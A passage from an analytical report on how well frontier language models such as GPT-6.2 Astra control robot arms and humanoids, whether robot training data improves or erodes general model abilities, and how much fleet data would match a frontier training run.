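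One reservation about the ranking is that Zhang and colleagues gave the language models, but not the dedicated models, a written description of each task and how it was scored. Another is that GPT-6 Astra's lead was small, and by 1 October Williams had written that it held first place only briefly.

By November, the newest language models had a clearer lead. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into an index. A difference in rating converts into odds as

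odds = 10^(difference / 400)

so a model rated 400 points higher is ten times as likely to outscore its rival on a given benchmark as to be outscored. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with 2,051 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Physical Intelligence's π0, the best model in the index two years earlier, has about 1,250. The gap gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1.

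Playground calculates that the leading model's odds of beating π0 used to double every five months and have doubled every five weeks since September. The faster pace depends heavily on two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart in November. The odds had stayed near 20 to 1 until then, so it is too early to treat five weeks as a trend. High odds also don't mean that a robot is useful, since a model that completes 6 per cent of its attempts outscores one that completes 5 per cent.

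### Tests on real arms

Researchers connected GPT-6 Astra to real robots within days of its release. Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the painting improved from one attempt to the next. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that, in a simple precision test, the robot put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

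The most careful test on real robot arms is probably Ember-0, from the robot infrastructure company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, including moving a crisp without crushing it, pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach and following instructions hidden on a sticky note. XDOF gives each model 30 attempts at every task and runs six identical workstations in parallel, so it can finish all 480 attempts in a day. People then label each step, missed grasp and collision.

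GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of its attempts in September. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Each model made 480 attempts, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate rose most for picking up bread with tongs, from 10 to 90 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model of any kind to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at unfolding the T-shirt.

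Soft objects such as rope and cloth are part of Beard's case for real experience. They change shape with every pull, so no fixed sequence of movements will work. A general model now sometimes succeeds with them without any practice on XDOF's robots, but its 41 per cent success rate is far below Paxton's minimum of 97 per cent.

Models are also getting better at precise work. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading model's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold.

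### A humanoid that can play the piano but not load a dishwasher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, has ten household and industrial tasks. A model first practises each task five times, writing notes and programs. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts, starting each attempt afresh with only its saved files.

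| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

In tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model managed to load a dishwasher, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No attempt at loading a washing machine ended with any laundry inside. The tests covered only language models, so the scores do not show whether a dedicated robot model would do better at these chores.

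The practice rounds are a kind of learning on the job, since the robot's experience helps it later. But the model's parameters stay the same, and it keeps only text and code. If this works well, a company could improve a robot at a particular job by giving a rented model notes from its working robots, without any training run.

Studies disagree on how well language models learn from examples in this way. Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot copied it on the first try. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues compared 340 pairs of attempts, where one attempt in each pair included an example of the same task in a different layout and the other did not. The examples lowered the success rate overall.

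### Time and money

These models are still very slow. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 15 seconds to produce each set of movements in the Ember-0 tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra takes 10.1 seconds. The arm has to wait for each set, so it can't react if a sleeve slips out of the gripper. Xu reports a delay of 18.56 seconds in another test of GPT-6 Astra and compares it with a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. At that speed, the model could make only about two decisions per part, whereas it could make up to 100 per attempt in the RoboDojo tests.

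Walking is harder still because a robot that waits will fall over. Berman and colleagues estimated that real-time control of a legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second, and the models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4. They paused the simulator while the models computed their decisions. Huxiu reports that when somebody had GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it ran for only five seconds.

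Cost varies widely with the task. Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt to move an object into a container. Xu describes a robot that took four hours and $55 in tokens to put a pen in a pen holder.

On the hardest tasks in the real-robot version of RoboDojo, Playground found that the best language model succeeded about one time in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in tokens, so a single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs $11 or $12. Playground therefore calculates that a model with a 90% success rate would need about three minutes and $12 per completed task, even at the same speed and token price. If progress continues at its pace since September, models would reach that success rate in about a year. At the slower pace of the previous two years, they would complete only about a quarter of these tasks by then.

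Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on simulation, partly because the models' unsafe movements had damaged equipment in their tests on real robots.

### A language model as supervisor

A frontier model costs less to use if it leaves most of the movement to a dedicated robot model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a study by the Chinese robotics company Galbot, paired Astra with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Astra corrected the robot's target and moved the gripper into a good position, and π0.5 then handled the contact. The pair succeeded 48 per cent of the time on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 attempts, the pair used 625 million tokens, while Astra on its own used 1.13 billion. The pair still used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt.

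Astra can also check another model's decisions. In a test Xu describes, it reviewed a VLA's proposed movements before the robot made them. The success rate rose from 5.8 to 25.8 per cent, without any new recordings or retraining.

Language models have only recently become able to help a vision-language-action model (VLA). When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA, older ones interfered so much that it lost most of its skill. The best ones preserved most of that skill and helped with some tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

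The pairings are fairly good evidence that robot data complements frontier training compute. The language model contributes an understanding of the task, learned through large-scale training, and the VLA contributes skill at handling contact, learned from robot data. Zhang and colleagues found the same division when they tested Astra alone. It often seemed to interpret a task correctly but then lift too low or approach at the wrong angle. They could not tell whether it lacked physical knowledge or was misjudging distances in the images.

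Touch might help with this. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) argues that most studies of Astra cover only particular benchmarks or settings, and it tests depth perception, learning from examples and the use of touch in one framework. Xu lists the use of touch among the model's strengths, along with handling unfamiliar scenes and correcting its own errors.

### Does robot skill come from coding skill?

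If robot control is a by-product of general training, models that are better at other things should also be better at controlling robots. Playground tested this by comparing 21 language models' ratings in its index with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that were better at programming were usually better with robots too. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two lists were in the same order.

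This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't prove that coding skill is the cause. The companies with the best coding models also have the most compute, the most image data and the most money to spend on robotics. And many tests let the model control the robot by writing code, so a model that codes better would score higher even if it had learned nothing new about the physical world.

Some of the newest models don't fit the pattern. Playground fitted a line to the 13 models released before October, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above it. By the index's formula, its odds of beating any given rival are nine times higher than its coding scores predict. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to it.

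Successive models from the same developer show the contrast more clearly:

| Change between versions | Average coding percentile | Robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | Up 317 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | Up 70 |

Google's model improved much more at coding and much less at robotics. Playground believes that some laboratories are now fine-tuning their models to control robots, though it says public results cannot confirm this. It also checked whether general intelligence could explain the difference, but GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 362 points higher than expected after controlling for coding and Artificial Analysis's general index.

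Another possible explanation is better spatial skill, which OpenAI had been improving for other reasons and which coding and general intelligence don't directly measure. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scores 95.9 per cent on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, it scores 92.7 per cent, up from 76.9. Choosing where to click in a screenshot is quite similar to choosing where to move a gripper in a camera image. Training on 3D design and computer use could therefore have improved robot control without any robot data, which would count as transfer.

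GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on RoboDojo, while GPT-6 Astra reached 22.5 per cent with the same software and instructions. GPT-5.5 was apparently failing almost at the start of each task, so something more basic had changed by GPT-6 Astra than a moderate improvement at each step. Such an improvement could produce a similar rise in completed tasks. If a task has ten steps, a model that gets each one right 62 per cent of the time will complete fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts, and raising that to 86 per cent brings the total to about 22 per cent. But a model that got 62 per cent of its steps right would also earn about 16 points out of 100 in partial credit if each step counted equally, and GPT-5.5 earned 1.1.

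### What OpenAI has disclosed

Vedder credits the change to first-person video and teleoperation data, and says GPT-6 Astra is the first publicly released model of its kind to use both in pretraining. He works for a competitor. He cites a test of the model's ability but no source for what was in its training data.

Others write as if the model had no robot training. Huxiu and Xu both say that it controls robot arms without robot-specific training. *JustRUA* (2026), which studies GPT-6 as a "robot-use" agent, places it among general-purpose models that receive "no robot training at all".

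Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "no robot training". Zhang and colleagues mean that nobody fine-tuned the model on robots or on these tasks for the evaluation. Outside researchers can vouch for that because they ran the tests, but they cannot know what OpenAI trained the model on before releasing it. Their results are therefore compatible with Vedder's claim.

OpenAI has published almost nothing that would show whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on robot data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to remove personal information. That section does not mention robots, and the launch announcement contains no robot tests. These omissions are only weak evidence that OpenAI did not train on robot data, because companies routinely keep their training data secret.

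OpenAI had the means to do what Vedder describes. In February 2025, 19 months before it released GPT-6 Astra, it began building a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data. By January 2026, the laboratory employed about 100 data collectors in three shifts and OpenAI was planning a second, according to ifeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites an investigation by Business Insider. It would be a little surprising if OpenAI had used none of those recordings to train its main model, but nobody has shown that it used any.

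OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team in November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The researchers joined the group that develops its general models, and the hardware staff moved to its applied division. OpenAI told Fortune that this would speed up its work on robots. The decision shows that OpenAI expects general models to run robots, but not whether it thinks those models need robot data. The two explanations will also be harder to separate in future, since the same group can now work on both.

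Anthropic's study is the best available measure of how well general training alone prepares a model to control robots, because the developer was describing its own models. Berman and colleagues wrote in July that a general-purpose chat model "with no robotics training" could sometimes put a plate on a stove or walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. The best of Anthropic's models at the time completed 5.5 per cent of the kitchen tasks. Some of what models learn in general training therefore transfers to robots, but how much of the later improvement this explains is unknown. OpenAI could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and publishing the results.

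### Robot data without a fleet

Neither explanation of Astra's results involves fleet learning. The model learned to control robots from text, code, images and computer use and, if Vedder is right, from data collected for that purpose. OpenAI plans to show a robot of its own in 2027, so it reached these results before it had a fleet to learn from.

The laboratory's output would also have been modest. If 100 people each recorded six usable hours a day for 300 days, they would produce 180,000 hours in a year. That is less than the 270,000 hours Generalist used to train GEN-0, and a company with enough money for a frontier training run could easily pay for that much recording.

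Supporters of deployment could reasonably reply that if robot data made the difference, a fleet's much larger and more varied data should help even more. Astra's results don't rule this out, but in that case they would support adding robot data to a very large training run, as Børnich proposes. They don't support the idea that a fleet owner could match Astra's general ability with a smaller one.

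Physical data seem to save compute for narrower skills. DM0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 each succeeded at RoboDojo's precision tasks more than four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Xiaomi's largest model in the scaling experiments had only 10.5 billion parameters. A small model trained on the right recordings can insert a tube better than one of the most expensive general models, but it can't do the mathematics, programming and research that people mainly use Astra for.

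A robot fleet may also remain valuable for the data it gathers in particular workplaces. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports Russ Tedrake's point that companies with robots in factories gather physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce. Tests of language models so far provide little evidence against this, because they measure whether a robot can do a task at all rather than whether it is reliable enough for a factory.

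## Whether robot data improve a model's other abilities

General training helps a model control robots, but a fleet owner can do without that training only if recordings of physical work also make a model better at language, mathematics, programming or science. Few studies test this directly, and most of the closest ones measure how much general ability a model loses when trained on robot data.

### A robot that reads library shelves

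The clearest positive result comes from *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a robot called Scanford that worked in Stanford University's East Asia Library for ten days, four hours a day. A full stocktake there takes five librarians about nine months, so the library does one only every 10 to 15 years. Most of the books are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and many spines are faded, damaged or partly hidden, which makes them hard for a vision-language model to read.

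Scanford is an arm on a wheeled base, with a camera at its wrist. It photographs each shelf from a preset height, rolls forward 30 centimetres and repeats. Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, then lists the title and call number of every book in the photograph.

To retrain the model, the team needed photographs with correct labels. Nobody wrote these by hand, because the library's catalogue could serve as an answer key:

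1. The robot's location implies a range of call numbers. The software looks up the books that belong there and adds them to the model's prompt.
2. The model works out which of those books are in the photograph. The catalogue can't settle this alone, since some books are on loan or in storage.
3. The software checks the model's answer. It keeps the photograph only if the titles closely match catalogue entries and neighbouring books are in the right order.

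This left 5,019 of 8,232 photographs. Retraining on them took no more than seven hours on a single chip.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying library books (71 photographs) | 32.4% | 71.8% |
| Reading difficult English text (644 images) | 24.8% | 46.6% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text (500 images) | 30.8% | 38.0% |

The two reading tests used public collections of images, so the results show that work in one library made the model better at reading elsewhere. The operational data relieved a shortage, because the web has few photographs of worn book spines with the correct text attached. But the gains levelled off after about an hour and a half of scanning, so a hundred more robots in the same library would probably have added little.

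The transfer was also only from one reading task to another. Grannen and colleagues tested nothing beyond text, and they used only the hardest part of each public collection. The training did not use the robot's movements, and a person pushing a camera on a trolley could have taken the same photographs.

The English gain was three times the Chinese one, which is also odd. The call numbers may have helped, since they put Latin letters and digits on every spine, or the model may have learned to answer in the tests' format. Training a second copy of the model on ordinary photographs of text would have shown how much of the gain came from the library data in particular.

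### How robot training erodes general knowledge

When developers train a vision-language model to produce robot actions, it usually gets worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training loss measures only errors in movement, so nothing prevents training from altering parameters that the model needs for those other tasks.

Training on robot data can appear to wipe out a model's ability to understand images. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, with the vision-language model it was built on. OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of 12 tests of image understanding. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL on robot recordings alone and tested it on POPE, which measures whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87 to 0.04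 per cent.

I would not read those zeros as a complete loss of knowledge.

POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to respond to every image with a movement. It could still have kept some of its knowledge.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA lost the most knowledge about traffic signs, arrows, public information and weather, but kept its knowledge of colours. The paper's explanation is that robot datasets contain colour cues that are useful for control, but nothing about those other subjects. If that is right, recordings from a packing line would protect very little general knowledge.

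### Ways to preserve what the model knew

The most common remedy, which Xiaomi used, is to mix web data into the robot training to help the model retain its older skills, but this does not work reliably. Yu and colleagues mixed equal amounts of robot data and general questions about images, and the model's scores still fell steeply. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.5 on web data, but *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) found that π0.5 answered only 8.2 per cent of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 53.8 per cent for PaliGemma, the model it started from.

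*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a further remedy, called knowledge insulation, developed by Physical Intelligence. Their VLA combines a pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, with a smaller network, the action expert, which produces smooth movements quickly. The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early errors are a poor guide to how the backbone should change. Ordinary training uses those errors to update the backbone anyway, which damages it.

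Knowledge insulation blocks that flow. The action expert can use the backbone's internal results, but its errors change only its own parameters. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting actions compressed into tokens, while also training on web data. It does need to learn something about movement, since the robot scored 0 per cent at folding shirts when the team froze the backbone completely.

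The method preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the older π0 picked up a piece of rubbish, while the insulated model moved the spoon. Web data helped most when the robot had to handle objects it had never seen. Each training step took about 20 per cent more compute, but the model needed far fewer steps than π0. Ai and colleagues still used both insulation and web data for π0.7. The main experiments measured robot behaviour, so they do not show how well the model could still answer general questions.

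Other teams have protected more of that ability. Hancock and colleagues wrote each action in plain language, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", so that robot data looked more like the text the model was trained on. This let them keep the model's original parameters fixed and train only a small set of new ones. But the model was slow, typically taking 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements.

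Aissi and colleagues repaired π0.5 after training. They subtracted PaliGemma's parameters from π0.5's, split the difference into many separate directions of change, and learned how much of each to keep. The merged model controlled a simulated robot about as well as π0.5 did.

| Remedy | General test | Original model | After robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OpenVLA) | Reading text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 |
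| Web data mixed in (π0.5) | Questions about photographs | 53.8 | 8.2 |
| Merging afterwards (π0.5) | Questions about photographs | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Actions written as language | Reading text in photographs | 68.9 | 64.9 |

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original model beside the copy they trained. Letting the trained copy use information from the frozen one raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5 to 58.4 per cent with one of the models they tried. The frozen copy keeps its original abilities, but robot data cannot improve them because its weights do not change.

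These remedies limit the damage to a model's other abilities, but robot data would have to improve those abilities to replace training compute. Aissi and colleagues' merged model scored below PaliGemma on all seven measures of language and vision. Hancock and colleagues' model scored above the original model on 3 of 12 tests, including one on reading charts. But when they trained another copy on the same robot data, with arbitrary tokens in place of the digits in the actions, it scored below the original on all 12. Since the physical content was identical, the three gains probably came from the way the team wrote the actions, or from chance.

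### Robot training that leaves general scores unchanged

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this question so far in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons in text, by reinforcement learning on simulated robot arms. The model steers the gripper directly, as GPT-6 Astra does. Its success rate on 40 simulated tabletop tasks rose from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. After further training on two more tasks, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had never controlled, while the original model had failed every time.

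The team then gave both versions the same nine general tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and understanding images. The average score changed by −0.15 points, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant, so learning to use a robot had neither measurably harmed nor helped the model. The team found no clear gain even on ERQA, the test that covers the kind of physical scenes robots work in.

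This is only moderate evidence against transfer. The training covered few tasks and took place in simulation, and a score of 98.5 in mathematics left almost no room for improvement. Tang and colleagues also argue that robot data belong in a model's earlier training, before developers refine it for particular uses. Børnich says much the same, but none of these experiments tests that version of his argument.

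Google has published less about the effect on general ability. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that GR-ER 1.5, a model that interprets scenes and plans a robot's work, kept its general ability on tests that included graduate-level science and programming, but again does not claim that it improved. The model did plan better for robots, making planning errors in 9 per cent of subtasks, compared with 25.5 per cent for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

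Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a later version, says that the company added physical-reasoning data to Gemini 3.5's training data. The card gives no scores for mathematics, science or programming. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* highlights robot-related skills, such as reading instruments and judging whether a task is finished.

Robot recordings can also teach a model to answer questions if people first turn the recordings into questions. In *RoboInter*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 230,000 recordings of teleoperated robots into over 2 million examples, with questions such as which way a gripper is moving or whether a subtask has succeeded. They report that training on these examples improved models' reasoning about manipulation. However, the method required a lot of human annotation, and the skills the models learned were still about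 robots.

### Why acting might teach more than watching

The theoretical case for transfer is that acting reveals causes, while watching reveals only what tends to happen together. Suppose a warehouse robot lifts heavy boxes with two arms and light ones with one, and the boxes look identical on camera. It drops 5 per cent of the heavy boxes and 1 per cent of the light ones. A model that only watches sees

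P(drop | two arms) = 5%

P(drop | one arm) = 1%

and could conclude that using two arms causes drops. If the robot tries both methods on heavy boxes, it might find

P(drop | do(two arms)) = 5%

P(drop | do(one arm)) = 20%

where "do" means that the robot chose the method regardless of what it would normally use. Two arms turn out to be much safer. A model that learned from many such trials might acquire a general understanding of cause and effect, as well as of weight, friction and balance. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) expresses a related hope, that action data combined with reasoning learned from the internet could let robots "deeply understand the physical world".

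A robot doing ordinary work runs few trials of this kind. The customer wants it to use the method that works, so it will lift heavy boxes with two arms and light ones with one, and its log will contain the same misleading pattern as the video. To learn more, the robot would have to use the worse method on purpose, and it would drop more boxes as a result.

Language models can also learn about causes without a body. They can change a line of code, run the program and see the result, and they can read about experiments in many fields. To improve a model's other abilities, robot experience would have to add something useful beyond physical work that these sources lack. Knowing how boxes fall is unlikely to help much with cell biology, though a general habit of testing assumptions might.

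### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train at least two models of the same size with the same total compute. Both would train on the same web data, except for a fixed share that researchers would replace with recordings from working robots for one model and with equally new data of another kind, such as video from worn cameras, for the other. Without the second model, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the robot data in particular or simply from training on something new.

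The developers could train a third model on the same robot recordings with the actions shuffled, so that they no longer matched their results. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from the images rather than from acting. The developers would add the data during pretraining and choose in advance hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They would also repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because a benefit in small models might disappear in large ones.

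The result would be a compute multiplier for recordings of robot work. A figure below 1 would mean that robot data had displaced something more useful. No published study appears to have measured this. None of the studies above trained a model on a commercial fleet's recordings and then tested it on mathematics, science or programming.

### Why usage data work better in programming

Software companies can learn from use much more cheaply. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described one example in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or carries on typing. Cursor used these choices for reinforcement learning. In a simple version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward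 for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make suggestions only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor could release a new version and gather the data for the next update in about two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

The model was handling over 400 million requests a day. Matching that would take 400,000 robots each making 1,000 attempts a day. Programmers also gave feedback as part of their normal work, whereas operators in the 96-robot experiment had to mark each attempt. Scanford is an exception among robots because its answers could be checked against the library's catalogue.

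Cheap checking matters because reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures. Tang and colleagues had their model attempt each simulated task several times from the same starting point, and scored each attempt as

A = (R − m)/s

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, the group teaches the model nothing. A simulator can restore the starting point instantly and report the outcome, and a computer can do the same for a program that has automatic tests. In a warehouse, somebody has to put the parcels back.

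Programmers sometimes accept code with mistakes in it, so their approval is an imperfect check. Cursor's figures also show only that its model made better suggestions in Cursor's own editor, which is the task it was deployed to do. But that task is programming, one of the abilities at issue, so Cursor can improve that ability without any transfer from physical work.

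## How much fleet data would equal a frontier training run

Recordings from working robots improve robot control, and a large fleet could produce more tokens in a year than the biggest language models train on. Whether that is enough for a frontier training run depends mostly on how many of those tokens contain information the model hasn't already learned.

### How little compute robot models use

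Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 robot manipulation models, all tested on real robots. It fitted one trend line to the largest of these and another to frontier models in other fields. From the gap between the lines in August 2025, it estimates that the largest manipulation models use around 1 per cent as much training compute as frontier models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
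|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (April 2025) | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (June 2025) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict1, fine-tuned on robot data (June 2025) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

The individual robot models are much further behind than the 1 per cent figure implies, because Grok 4 is well above the frontier trend line and PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large frozen language model, raises the robot trend line. Given Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the robot line alone, the gap could be from about 20 to 400 times.

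Even these totals overstate the compute used for robotics training, because Epoch AI counts the full training history of any parameters that affect the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. The largest robot-specific training effort it could estimate was GR00T-N1.5, at about 10²³ FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. But the totals also leave out the compute developers use to generate training data. NVIDIA used its Cosmos world models to produce data for the earlier GR00T-N1, and the largest of them took about 20 times as much compute to train as GR00T-N1.

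Frontier runs have probably grown a lot since then, though Grok 4 remains the largest on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has continued, the largest runs in December 2026 use roughly 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

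The gap has disappeared for some robots, because the two highest-ranked models in Playground's index are frontier language models. The comparison now applies only to models built specifically for robots.

### A shortage of data or a surplus of compute

Epoch AI thinks the gap reflects limits on how well developers can use compute. Many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that train far larger models for other purposes, so they could have used more compute. After consulting robotics experts, Epoch AI concluded that scarce data is a key constraint, and it thinks hardware may be another.

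*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an example of that constraint. For models pretrained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of recordings, the error on unseen recordings fell at first and then rose, because the models had started to memorise their training data. The developers stopped those runs early, since more compute would only have made the models worse. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling, and compute became the limit instead.

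The same gap can also be a reason to expect sudden progress. If the data shortage ended, a developer could use existing chips to increase the compute behind its robot models a hundredfold. Epoch AI calls this a compute overhang and says it could lead to faster gains. This is compatible with the first reading of the gap, which describes robotics before the data arrive. But a fleet owner would benefit from the overhang only if it also had the chips or could rent them.

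Developers can already use some of that compute without a fleet. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen 552-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to a small network that they trained to produce robot movements. With 10 demonstrations per task, this system succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time on one set of simulated tasks, slightly more often than a system using a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50. On a real robot, the system with the larger model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the system with the smaller model.

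Those backbones differed in more than size. On a harder test with altered scenes and objects, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version. Still, in simulated kitchens the 552-billion-parameter model's lead grew from about five points to nine when the team raised demonstrations per task from 30 to 100. That is what one would expect if data and compute are complements.

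### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg measures the shortage of robot data in years rather than FLOP. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

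The first figure is easy to check with a rough calculation. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would take about 90,000 years to finish them.

The rest of the estimate depends on generous assumptions. It treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot work, assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and keeps the collection rate constant. Goldberg holds the rate constant to make a point about current rates, which have already changed. GEN-1 trained on over half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years, but people with wearable devices made most or all of them, and Goldberg counts only video paired with a robot's motion commands. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still described a massive shortage.

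Tokens from text and from robots also contain very different amounts of information. A sentence usually adds something new, while two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. Paxton's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* therefore counts only one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. At that rate, one robot would have to record nonstop for about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the size of the language model Llama 2's training dataset. Paxton multiplies this by ten to account for downtime and useless recordings, then rounds up to 70,000 years.

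Paxton then lowers the total again. A thousand robots would need 70 years, which he divides by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, leaving 0.7 years. The second division seems too generous. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of video, the total is 21 years of data rather than the 100 he assumes, and the project would take a little over three years. His conclusion still holds, because he expects a billion-dollar project lasting a few years. But it depends on the thousand robots doing varied and interesting work, which he says most deployed robots do not do.

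### Ten thousand robots for a year

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 robots and records everything they do. None of the assumptions below is a measurement.

| Illustrative assumption | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10,000 | |
| Working time | 16 hours a day, 300 days a year | 48 million hours |
| Tokens per second | 512 | 88 trillion tokens |
| Model size | 10 billion parameters | |
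| Passes through the data | 1 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last line uses the earlier formula, C ≈ 6ND. The fleet is ambitious but possible. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world built about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms in 2025.

Kadam and Parsa find that the robot data reported for leading robot models ranges from 10,000 to 20,000 hours. By volume, this fleet would record at least 2,400 times as much, and it would close Goldberg's gap in about 18 years. Its 88 trillion tokens would exceed the tens of trillions that Potter says the biggest AI models train on.

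One training pass over the same year of recordings takes only about a quarter as much compute as training GPT-4, and 1 per cent as much as training Grok 4. According to Jaeho Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at the end of 2025. At that speed, it would finish one pass over the fleet's recordings in about eight hours.

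The token count is also fairly arbitrary. A rate of 512 tokens a second could mean two images a second at 256 tokens each. Paxton's rule gives 10 tokens a second, and a developer who kept every image at that size from three cameras running at 30 frames a second would have 23,040.

| Tokens per second (illustrative) | Tokens in a year | One pass, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
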